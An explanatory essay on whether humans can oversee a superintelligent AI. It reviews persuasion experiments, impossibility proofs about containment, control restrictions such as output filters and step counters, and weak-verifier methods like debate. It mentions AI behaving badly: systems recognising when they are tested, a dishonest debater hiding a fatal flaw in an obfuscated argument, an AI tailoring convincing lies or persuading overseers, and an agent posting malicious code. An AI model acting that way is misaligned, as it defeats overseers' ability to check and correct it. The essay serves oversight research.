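Quantum physics is the usual test case because its theory works extremely well, yet almost nobody finds it natural. If a particle can reach a detector by two routes, quantum theory gives each route an *amplitude*, which in a simple case is an ordinary number that may be negative. Physicists add the amplitudes of the open routes and square the result to get the probability that the particle arrives. If each amplitude is ½, the probability is (½)² = ¼ with one route open and (½ + ½)² = 1 with both open. If one amplitude is ½ and the other is −½, the probability is still ¼ with only one route open, but it is (½ − ½)² = 0 with both open, so opening the second route stops the particle from arriving.

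A schoolchild can do this arithmetic, but it is hard to picture what the particle is doing. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer suggests that quantum physics is close to the limit of what people can comprehend, since a century of work has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of it. Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful, because experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why, and different mathematical versions of the theory give physicists different ways to think about it. Deutsch believes that people already have the explanation in the many-worlds interpretation, on which the particle interferes with its counterparts in other universes, but physicists have not agreed on this.

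Whoever is right, physicists can use the theory to predict experiments and to catch mistakes in other people's predictions. They could do the same with a superintelligence's predictions, so being unable to picture something need not prevent people from overseeing it. McGinn's kind of closure would be much worse, because people would have no theory to check the predictions with.

One test of whether that kind of closure exists is to try to teach people something that a machine has learned and they have not. Quantum physics cannot serve as the test, because people discovered the theory themselves.

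### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They collected positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program preferred different moves, and searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, based on 17,184 positions from each.

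Four grandmasters then tried to learn these concepts. They included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title the following year. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

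| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, and in one continuation this allowed White to give up the queen and come out ahead. The grandmaster had missed the idea, but saw at once that it was clever when he read the program's analysis. Overseers may likewise be able to recognise good ideas they could not have found.

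The numbers are small, and the study had no comparison group who practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The teaching did not seem to work for at least one concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster who studied it solved one of its puzzles before the lesson and failed another afterwards. In the final test, players sometimes considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it, perhaps because they trusted their old principles more.

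The results are still evidence against a hard limit, at least in chess. But Schut and colleagues had discarded the concepts that another AI could not learn, so they were unlikely to find anything unteachable. Their pupils were also among the best players in the world, and they remained far weaker than AlphaZero after learning a few of its ideas.

### Humans aligned with ants

Conitzer considers a gap too large for teaching to close. Nobody can give an example of an option that people could never conceive of, so he imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. He writes seven short memoirs in the voices of those humans. He assumes that each method of alignment is technically possible and asks whether the ants should be satisfied with it.

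1. Humans do the ants' own tasks. They build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but never develop science. When a disease kills the ants, the humans have no idea what to do.
2. Humans may do anything, and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants in order to kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats a large number of ants before the humans kill it, and the ants could not even understand what an anteater farm is.
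3. Humans may study the world in their free time, but what they do for the ants stays the same. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it. With fewer bridges to build, they have more time for study.
4. Humans may only give the ants information, much as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose that a "Scientist AI" should only answer questions. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infectious disease.
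5. Humans may act on their own theories, but only in ways the ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal is forbidden because it is too far beyond anything the ants understand, and many colonies collapse.
6. Humans may do anything that leaves the ant hill and other sacred things unchanged. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who must stay on Earth even if they would have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.
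7. Humans do what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

Under all the rules that limit humans to what ants can understand, ants die of the fungus. Without such limits, the ants have little say in what happens to them. The last memoir resembles plans to have an AI infer people's wants from their behaviour, as in the off-switch game. But Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from space travel, since they would have to be something other than ants to have an opinion on it. The council might decide to maximise the ants' pleasure instead, but that would be the humans' idea of what is good for ants. He adds that people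 may be more comfortable leaving such decisions to a superintelligence if there are objective moral truths for it to discover, though those truths might not favour humans.

Conitzer concedes that the analogy is "very much broken", because ants and humans both evolved, whereas people will create the AI. He does not think this affects his argument, which is about what success would look like, not how to achieve it.

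Language is a more damaging difference. Ants can't tell the humans that the colony is ill, ask what the white powder is for, or learn a new word. People could ask for aspirin and notice that it worked long before anyone could explain how. If the fifth rule had allowed any action whose results the ants could recognise, it might have allowed the antifungal, provided they could notice that they had stopped dying.

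Language solves only part of the problem. A four-year-old can talk, but her parents will not get far in explaining why they chose a fixed-rate mortgage. She can tell them that she wants to live near her friends, and good parents will take that into account, but she cannot help them work out what she would want if she understood mortgages. People in her position could ask a superintelligence for a cure and find out whether it worked, which answers much of the first five memoirs. They would struggle more with the last two, where they could not understand the options themselves.

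Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers really have a weaker system in mind, and he describes five possibilities:

- an AI that is better than people at everything, but not by so much that they could not follow it with effort and help;
- an AI with special abilities, which might "outspeed" or "outscale" people while understanding some things less well than they do;
- a shallow imitator of people that is nevertheless effective enough to be dangerous;
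- an AI that is not superintelligent but can build one that is;
- an AI that is intellectually far superior but does not know what it is like to be human.

He thinks an AI with special abilities is more realistic than one that is only a little ahead, and that such a system could cause a disaster before anyone builds a true superintelligence. Delay, sampling and summaries are more promising for overseeing this kind of system, since much of the gap would be in speed and scale. He also warns that the alignment methods researchers can most easily test today are relatively unlikely to work on an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants.

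His argument allows for a superintelligence that people could oversee. He describes an AI only a little ahead of humans, which understands every subject at the level a very talented person could just about reach in one after a lifetime of study. Such an AI would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, because no human is that good at everything. But for each of its ideas, there might be somebody who could follow it.

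### Persuasion and the room above human ability

The size of the gap also depends on the task, because some tasks leave little room for improvement. Even a superintelligence could not beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that other tasks are so hard that no amount of intelligence would help much. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a reliable forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people.

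Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters more for oversight than most other skills, because a system that could persuade its overseers to do anything would not need to escape their control.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. Compared with a chat about something else, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3. AI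 shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid research.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to the canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person, and talking to the AI raised them by about 21p.

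These results count against the idea that human experts are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in writing between strangers. They do not directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because people who give 21p to a children's charity are not really acting against their own interests.

Most of the AI's advantage in this study seems to come from speed and volume, not from arguments that no human could have thought of. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message, which averaged 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, and matched it against debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The two sides tied. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across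 all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

An overseer could therefore weaken an AI's influence by insisting on short, slow messages. But an AI that only ties with coached champions still shifts opinions by about ten points. Participants were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, so an overseer also needs time and some independent way to check facts.

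Among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion but less so about oversight, because an overseer who regrets an approval six months later may be unable to reverse it.

### Where the gap runs the other way

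On some easy questions, people are still more reliable than the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. The researchers built the test around questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

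Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, so people may still judge what is in a photograph better than models do. Even a system that is right 97% of the time has about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 independent judgments.

Overseers can catch some of a system's mistakes without knowing the right answer by checking whether its answers are consistent. If a system gives contradictory answers to two versions of the same question, at least one of them must be wrong. This check will catch fewer mistakes as systems become more consistent, and it cannot catch a mistake that the system makes every time.

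## Arguments that the gap makes oversight impossible

Delay, sampling and consistency checks all let some mistakes through. Several writers argue that no method could catch every mistake, because of limits on what anyone can compute, control, predict or understand. If they are right, the impossibility of oversight follows from mathematics or from the definition of superintelligence, and can be established without experiments.

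### Undecidability

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a programmer had a tester that could. She could use it to write a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and asks the tester whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the tester answers that it would, the contrary program runs forever. Otherwise, the contrary program halts. When she gives the contrary program its own text, it does the opposite of what the tester answered, so the tester is wrong either way. No such tester can exist, so computer scientists call this problem, the halting problem, *undecidable*.

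In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it will ever print the letter X, although a program can easily count the lines in other programs.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; final journal version 2021) applied these results to AI. It defines containment as having a strategy that stops a superintelligence whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. The proof has five steps.

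1. Suppose that a test could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program M and write a new program that runs M in isolation and then, if M finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmless exactly if M never halts.
4. So the test for harm would also reveal whether M halts, whatever M is.
5. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every program, so the test for harm cannot exist.

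Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so people could contain it only with a test that works on all programs.

The proof is valid, but it leaves open whether people could check a particular program, especially one designed to be checked. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They had written it mostly in C, an unrestricted language, in which people can also write programs that nobody can analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues think formal proofs suit restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but not a superintelligence. In their view, a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty would need an unrestricted language and the whole state of the world as its input. As seL4 shows, people can check some programs written in an unrestricted language. But seL4 has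 fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and its specification is far more precise than any definition of harm to people.

A question that is undecidable in general can still have an answer in the cases people care about. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", the programs for a very simple kind of computer that write the most symbols before they halt. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states was a busy beaver, because about 40 others seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that the best known program, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is a busy beaver.

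An overseer can also reject every program that nobody has proved harmless. If the proofs are sound and the definition of harm is right, she will never approve a harmful program, but she will also reject some harmless ones. This strategy does not meet the impossibility proof's definition of containment, which requires allowing every harmless program.

The proof does not depend on how intelligent anyone is. The program that runs M and then does harm might be ten lines long, and a superintelligence could not reliably test all such programs either. Undecidability therefore cannot explain why oversight would become impossible as the capability gap grows. People already face this limit and still run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety.

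### Systems that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem and conclude that builders should start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that keep them safe, rather than train an arbitrary AI and then try to find out whether it is safe.

Their simplest design is a filter. A separate program, the judge, examines each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one. This guarantees that nothing the judge would reject gets out, even if people know nothing about the model inside.

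The filter works only if the model finishes and produces an output to judge. AI agents work in loops that may never end, so Melo and colleagues want every system to stop within a fixed number of steps. Their proposals include a counter that forces the system to stop and a penalty, subtracted from its reward, that grows with time until it outweighs anything the system could gain by continuing. The counter is safer, because the penalty works only if the system is really pursuing that reward, and whether it is pursuing it is one of the things people wanted to find out.

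Checking a system that always stops is possible in principle but may take too long. If a model accepts questions of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, there are 2³²⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁹⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The filter avoids this problem by checking only the outputs the model produces, but it slows the system and replaces some answers with useless ones.

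It also needs a judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty. Nobody could write a program that reliably approves good fifty-year birth policies and rejects bad ones. A filter that examines outputs one at a time could also miss harm that a thousand acceptable outputs cause together.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that a guarantee for one fixed machine is not enough if the machine can rewrite itself. He argues that no general method can tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. This is correct for changes in general, because a harmless program might have a next version that runs M and then does harm. But his proof does not quite establish it. In his example, a system is safe if it answers every input, and every change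 destroys that property, so anyone could predict the result. As before, people could refuse any change that came without a proof of safety.

He also proves that if a checker looks at only finitely many cases, there is a system that behaves well in exactly those cases and badly in all others. This is a serious warning about testing, especially since some AI systems can tell when people are testing them. The result does not apply to proofs, which can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, people can prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without trying every pair.

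A third objection concerns the plan to have one AI supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to check everything about a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor may not have to check everything. A proof checker, for example, is far simpler than an AI that finds proofs, and people can examine the checker directly.

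Others accept that full control is impossible and look for a substitute. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, propose a population of AI agents with different aims to keep any single agent from dominating. They ran ten debates among chatbots and found that contrarian participants changed the opinions of openly available models more often than those of proprietary ones. The comparison is uneven because a human played the contrarian with the proprietary models, while other AI models did so with the open ones. Changing a chatbot's opinion is also very different from restraining a superintelligence, and agents with different aims might still cooperate against people.

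### Requisite variety

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, formulated a law about regulators. A regulator keeps something within bounds despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Suppose the regulator faces 1,000 kinds of disturbance and has 10 possible responses, and two different disturbances never lead to the same outcome when the regulator responds to them in the same way. Then at most 10 disturbances can lead to any one outcome, one for each response. So the 1,000 disturbances must lead to at least 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 different outcomes, whichever responses the regulator chooses. Keeping the outcome the same every time would take 1,000 responses.

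Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, measured on a logarithmic scale, so subtracting them corresponds to dividing the underlying numbers. K is buffering, which reduces variety without any response, as thick walls reduce the variation in a room's temperature.

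In the argument against oversight, the superintelligence is the source of the disturbances and its overseers are the regulator. If it can take vastly more kinds of action than they have responses for, they cannot keep outcomes within the narrow range they want.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) use the law of requisite variety to argue that people cannot oversee companies' AI agents without help. They think oversight would be possible with tools that multiply the variety people can handle until it at least equals the agents' peak variety. If the agents produced 100,000 kinds of situation and a team could handle 500, its tools would have to multiply its capacity by 200. This condition is hard to test because somebody has to decide what counts as a different kind of situation. If the tools are AI systems, people have to oversee them too.

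Ashby's law is true under its assumptions, one of which is that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. An off switch violates this assumption, because switching a system off before it acts leads to much the same outcome whichever of 1,000 things it was about to do. Overseers can also reduce the number of disturbances by allowing the system to do only a few kinds of thing, and they may find a hundred different outcomes acceptable. For example, a restaurant owner whose chef can cook a thousand dishes does not need a thousand responses if the owner accepts any dish that is good and makes nobody ill.

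Principia Cybernetica Web similarly notes that a bacterium can only move randomly more often or less often, yet these two actions let it find food and avoid many different poisons. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) goes further and calls the principle "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology", which gives designers one strategy among others.

Overseers may need only two responses to any plan, "allow" and "stop", but judging which one to use is a harder problem. Telukunta and colleagues cite a later theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which states that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. The model can leave out a great deal. For example, a lifeguard can watch fifty swimmers because she mainly needs to know whether their heads are above water. People overseeing a superintelligence would need to find an equally simple sign of trouble, and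 Ashby's law does not show whether one exists.

### Unpredictability

Anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player could make the same moves and play just as well. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues on this basis that no human can always predict the moves of the best chess programs, since otherwise people could beat them.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the same thought into a proof about superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict all its decisions, she could make those decisions too, and would be as intelligent as it is. By definition no person is, so nobody can predict them all. The idea goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that authors trying to imagine the future were running into "an opaque wall", and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. The worry for oversight is that people cannot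 prevent a harmful decision they could not foresee.

The proof assumes that the person makes the prediction in her own head. A programmer with a copy of a chess program can often predict its next move by running the copy, and this does not make her a better player. To predict a superintelligence this way, she would have to give the copy exactly the same information as the original. Even then it might give a different answer, because many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random.

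Yudkowsky thought that people could still know some things about a more intelligent agent. A beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, but he can predict that he will lose, and the better his opponent is, the surer he can be. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky on this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they knew that it would play to win. Bostrom argued that if people knew what a superintelligence valued, they could predict a great deal about the world it would create.

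This reply depends on knowing what the system is trying to do. Deep Blue's developers chose its goal, and the rules of chess prevented it from doing anything outrageous to achieve it. A superintelligence might have a goal that nobody intended, and then a prediction that assumed the intended goal would be wrong. Even if the goal is right, people care how the system reaches it. For example, the agent that posted malicious code online to complete a challenge was pursuing the goal that people had set.

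People can still oversee actions they could not have predicted if the system has to propose each one and wait for approval. A grandmaster who had missed AlphaZero's bishop move understood it when he saw the program's analysis. Such review would not help with what some AI researchers call *strong cognitive uncontainability*, where a system can win using options that people could not have invented and would not understand even if they glimpsed them. The proof about prediction does not show whether a superintelligence would have many such options, because that depends on the quality of its ideas.

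Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability rules out an AI that is 100% safe, but that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

### Incomprehensibility

Even a system that waits for approval is hard to oversee if people cannot understand its explanations. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that for some decisions of a superintelligence, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

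He gives the example of a neural network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would list all the facts and all the numbers inside the network, and nobody would learn anything from it. A short explanation might mention only the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

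He supports this with an argument about compression. There are 8 sequences of three binary digits but only 7 shorter ones, counting the empty sequence, so no method can give each of the 8 its own shorter code. The same is true at every length. If an explanation is a shorter version of everything that went into a decision, some decisions have no explanation.

He also argues that some explanations would be too hard for any human to understand, as quantum physics is for a four-year-old. A parent explaining where babies come from may tell a five-year-old that a seed from the daddy and an egg from the mommy join together, because she wouldn't understand the full account.

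But an explanation can leave out most of what happened and still be accurate about what matters. Suppose the bank's system adds up points and approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant loses 6 points for his income and 3 for his debts, and gains 5 from the other 98 facts together, so he scores −4. If the bank tells him this, he has a short, accurate and sufficient reason for the rejection. A real neural network combines facts in more complicated ways, but the bank can still change the income figure, run the system again and tell him whether the answer would have been different.

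The compression argument also proves less than Yampolskiy needs. Most long sequences of digits are random and have no shorter description, but good decisions usually depend on patterns in the world, which people can often describe briefly. An overseer also doesn't need to reconstruct everything that went into a decision to judge it.

Yampolskiy's own chess example suggests this. He writes that a superintelligent program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. That would justify the move without revealing how the program found it. The full justification might still be long. If the opponent had three possible replies at each of the 11 turns before checkmate, there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play. A person could follow any one of them and ask about the line she thought most likely to fail.

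It is hard to know which parts of an explanation are relevant. The story about the seed and the egg is good enough for a curious child, but not for an adult deciding whether to have fertility treatment. If the system chooses what to leave out, it may omit the part that would have made people refuse. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor a convincing lie to what a particular person can understand. So the overseers have to choose the questions themselves, and they may not know what to ask about plans far beyond their understanding. This is the most serious of the four arguments for the impossibility thesis, because it becomes stronger as the gap grows. However, it does not show how large the gap would have to be to make oversight impossible, or that every important decision would be beyond the overseers' understanding.

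### What the limits leave

No general method can correctly classify every system as safe or unsafe, and no account of everything a superintelligence does can be both complete and readable. People can restrict the system enough to oversee it, but each restriction makes it less useful. Gumbau Mezquita discusses the first four restrictions below, and the last comes from Melo and colleagues.

| Restriction | What overseers gain | What people give up |
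|---|---|---|
| The system may take only actions that a simple monitor can check | The monitor can block a forbidden action before it happens | Useful actions that are too complicated for the monitor |
| The system must prove that an action or a change to itself is safe | Overseers need to check only the proof and what it claims | Time, and safe actions that are too hard to prove safe |
| The system may plan only a few steps ahead | The plans are small enough to examine | Long-term strategies, such as a fifty-year birth policy |
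| The system may only answer questions, without access to the outside world | People decide whether to act on an answer | Anything that requires the system to act for itself or react quickly |
| The system must stop after a fixed number of steps | No task can continue without limit | Tasks that take longer |

The theorems do not show how much usefulness people would lose, and the loss probably varies greatly between tasks. In mathematics, requiring a proof sacrifices little usefulness, because people want a proof anyway. A more intelligent system might reduce the loss from some restrictions, since it could find proofs of safety that a weaker system would miss. But it could not prove that a birth policy was good for families until people had defined "good for families" precisely.

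## How a weaker checker can verify a stronger reasoner

Demanding a proof of safety helps overseers only if they can check the proof with less ability than it took to find it. This is often possible, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a person can check a sudoku solution in a minute even if the puzzle took an hour to solve. For some problems, the checker can be almost arbitrarily weaker than the system that found the answer.

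### Checking a product without redoing it

A *matrix* is a table of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply matrix A by matrix B is to pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply the matching numbers and add up the results, which gives one entry of the answer for each pair. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the answer has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, for a total of a billion.

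In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check the answer. Suppose a system gives C as the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, A and B. The checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two results always match. Multiplying a table by a list takes a million multiplications, and each round does it three times, so 20 rounds take about 60 million.

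A small example shows why the test works. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), and A times (11, 15) is (41, 93). C times r is (41, 94), so the test detects the error. If r is (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43) and the test misses it. Of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s, the two that end in 1 reveal the error.

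The same reasoning covers tables of any size. A wrong entry affects the comparison only if its place in r holds a one. Whatever the other places hold, at most one of the two possible values, zero or one, can hide the error. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most ½, and 20 rounds all miss it with probability at most (½)²⁰, less than one in a million. A checker who used the same 60 million multiplications to recalculate 60,000 randomly chosen entries would miss a single wrong entry 94% of the time.

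This guarantee does not depend on what produced C. A superintelligence that could not predict r before committing to an answer would be no more likely than a careless student to get a wrong product past the test, so a large capability gap does not by itself make checking impossible.

### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* that it does not trust. Suppose a woman says that two wines taste different, but her husband cannot tell them apart. Once she has tried both, he repeatedly tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass out of her sight and asks her which wine it is. If she can taste the difference, she will be right every time, but if she is guessing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Her answers can therefore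 make him almost certain that the wines differ, even though he cannot taste the difference himself.

An interactive proof must have two properties.

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability.

Around 1990 a series of papers, including one by Adi Shamir, established how much such a verifier can check, a result known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an interactive proof can settle when the verifier's working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with unlimited time if its memory obeys the same limit. One such question is whether the first player can force a win at Go within a set number of moves, on a board of any given size. Searching every line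 of play might take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer has to store only the line it is on. According to the theorem, a prover that knew the answer could convince an ordinary computer of it in a feasible time, and even a prover with unlimited computing power could almost never convince it of the wrong answer.

The weaker side gets the right answer despite this enormous gap in ability. But the method needs the rules of the problem written out in full, because the verifier's questions come from turning those rules into algebra. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract, which is correct only if a lawyer would judge every passage correct. Nobody can write out the rules of that judgment, so the verifier can only ask a person, and Shamir's method fails for calculations that depend on such answers. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026),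 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think it implausible that anyone could adapt the method, because they would have to "read the code" behind human judgment.

### Debate

Adding a second prover avoids this difficulty. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

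"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which a person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. It follows a single line of argument and doesn't cover everything relevant to the choice, but if both sides argue as well as possible, the result on that line is evidence about all the others.

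Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a debate can narrow a large dispute to one step that the judge can check. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge doesn't want to test a thousand numbers, so Alice has to split her total. She says there are 95 below 500, which is true, and 74 from 500 to 999, where there are 73. Bob disputes the second figure. Alice splits it again, into 37 primes from 500 to 749 and 37 from 750 to 999, and Bob disputes the latter, which should be 36. After about ten halvings, Alice is defending a claim about one number, such as that 851 is prime. The judge divides 851 by 23, gets 37, and rules against her.

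The judge has done a few additions and checked whether one number is prime. A billion numbers would take about 30 halvings instead of ten. If Alice had said 168 and split it honestly, Bob would have ended at a number she was right about, whichever halves he disputed.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to a feasible amount of work can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, provided both sides play perfectly. A single prover can handle the same class of questions, but Chen and colleagues note that the debate result still holds when some of the steps consist of asking a person.

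Whether real systems would play this way depends on the central claim of the 2018 paper, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" treats this claim as something to test in each setting, and raises doubts about some of its own cases. In one, two systems argue over a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice names the lemma she says is the first mistake, and Bob breaks it down until they disagree about a single inference. The judge can see from its form that the inference is valid, without knowing what half the words mean. But people may not be good at checking sentences they don't understand, and a debater might slip in one that only looks logical.

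### How little of a debate the judge has to read

A debate could be far too long for anyone to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge needs to see. They considered a *circuit*, a calculation broken down into *gates* that each combine two bits (zeros or ones) into one by a fixed rule.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
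2. Bob either accepts her calculation or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then reads Alice's value for it and for its two inputs, and applies the rule.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have at least one gate wrong. If she has made no mistake, Bob has nothing to point to. Identifying one gate among s takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more, so the judge inspects at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits.

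Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended this to every question that debate can settle efficiently, and found that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For example, if a mathematician could rely on an opponent to find any error in a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even an enormous computer-checkable one, the mathematician would need to read only the step the opponent chose.

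Debate reduces only the amount the judge has to read. Alice still has to write out a trillion values, and Bob has to be able to find the bad one. The paper assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge never misreads a bit, and it leaves open what happens when some of the steps are questions about human values. A judge also has to do more than read. The last step of a debate about a contract might be whether one clause is fair, and a lawyer could need a week to reach that one-bit answer.

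### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the original theory, Bob can solve any problem, however long it takes, and so can always find Alice's error, but real AI systems cannot do this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest system can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. This method covers fewer questions, however, because the honest system must be able to write out the whole calculation in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation written this way may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that another AI could judge is short. The debaters then have to break the question into parts as they go and follow one path through them, as in the dispute about primes.

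A dishonest debater can exploit that. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of a 2020 post by the researcher Beth Barnes, describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Through these tests, researchers discovered that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*, and Barnes had no remedy for it.

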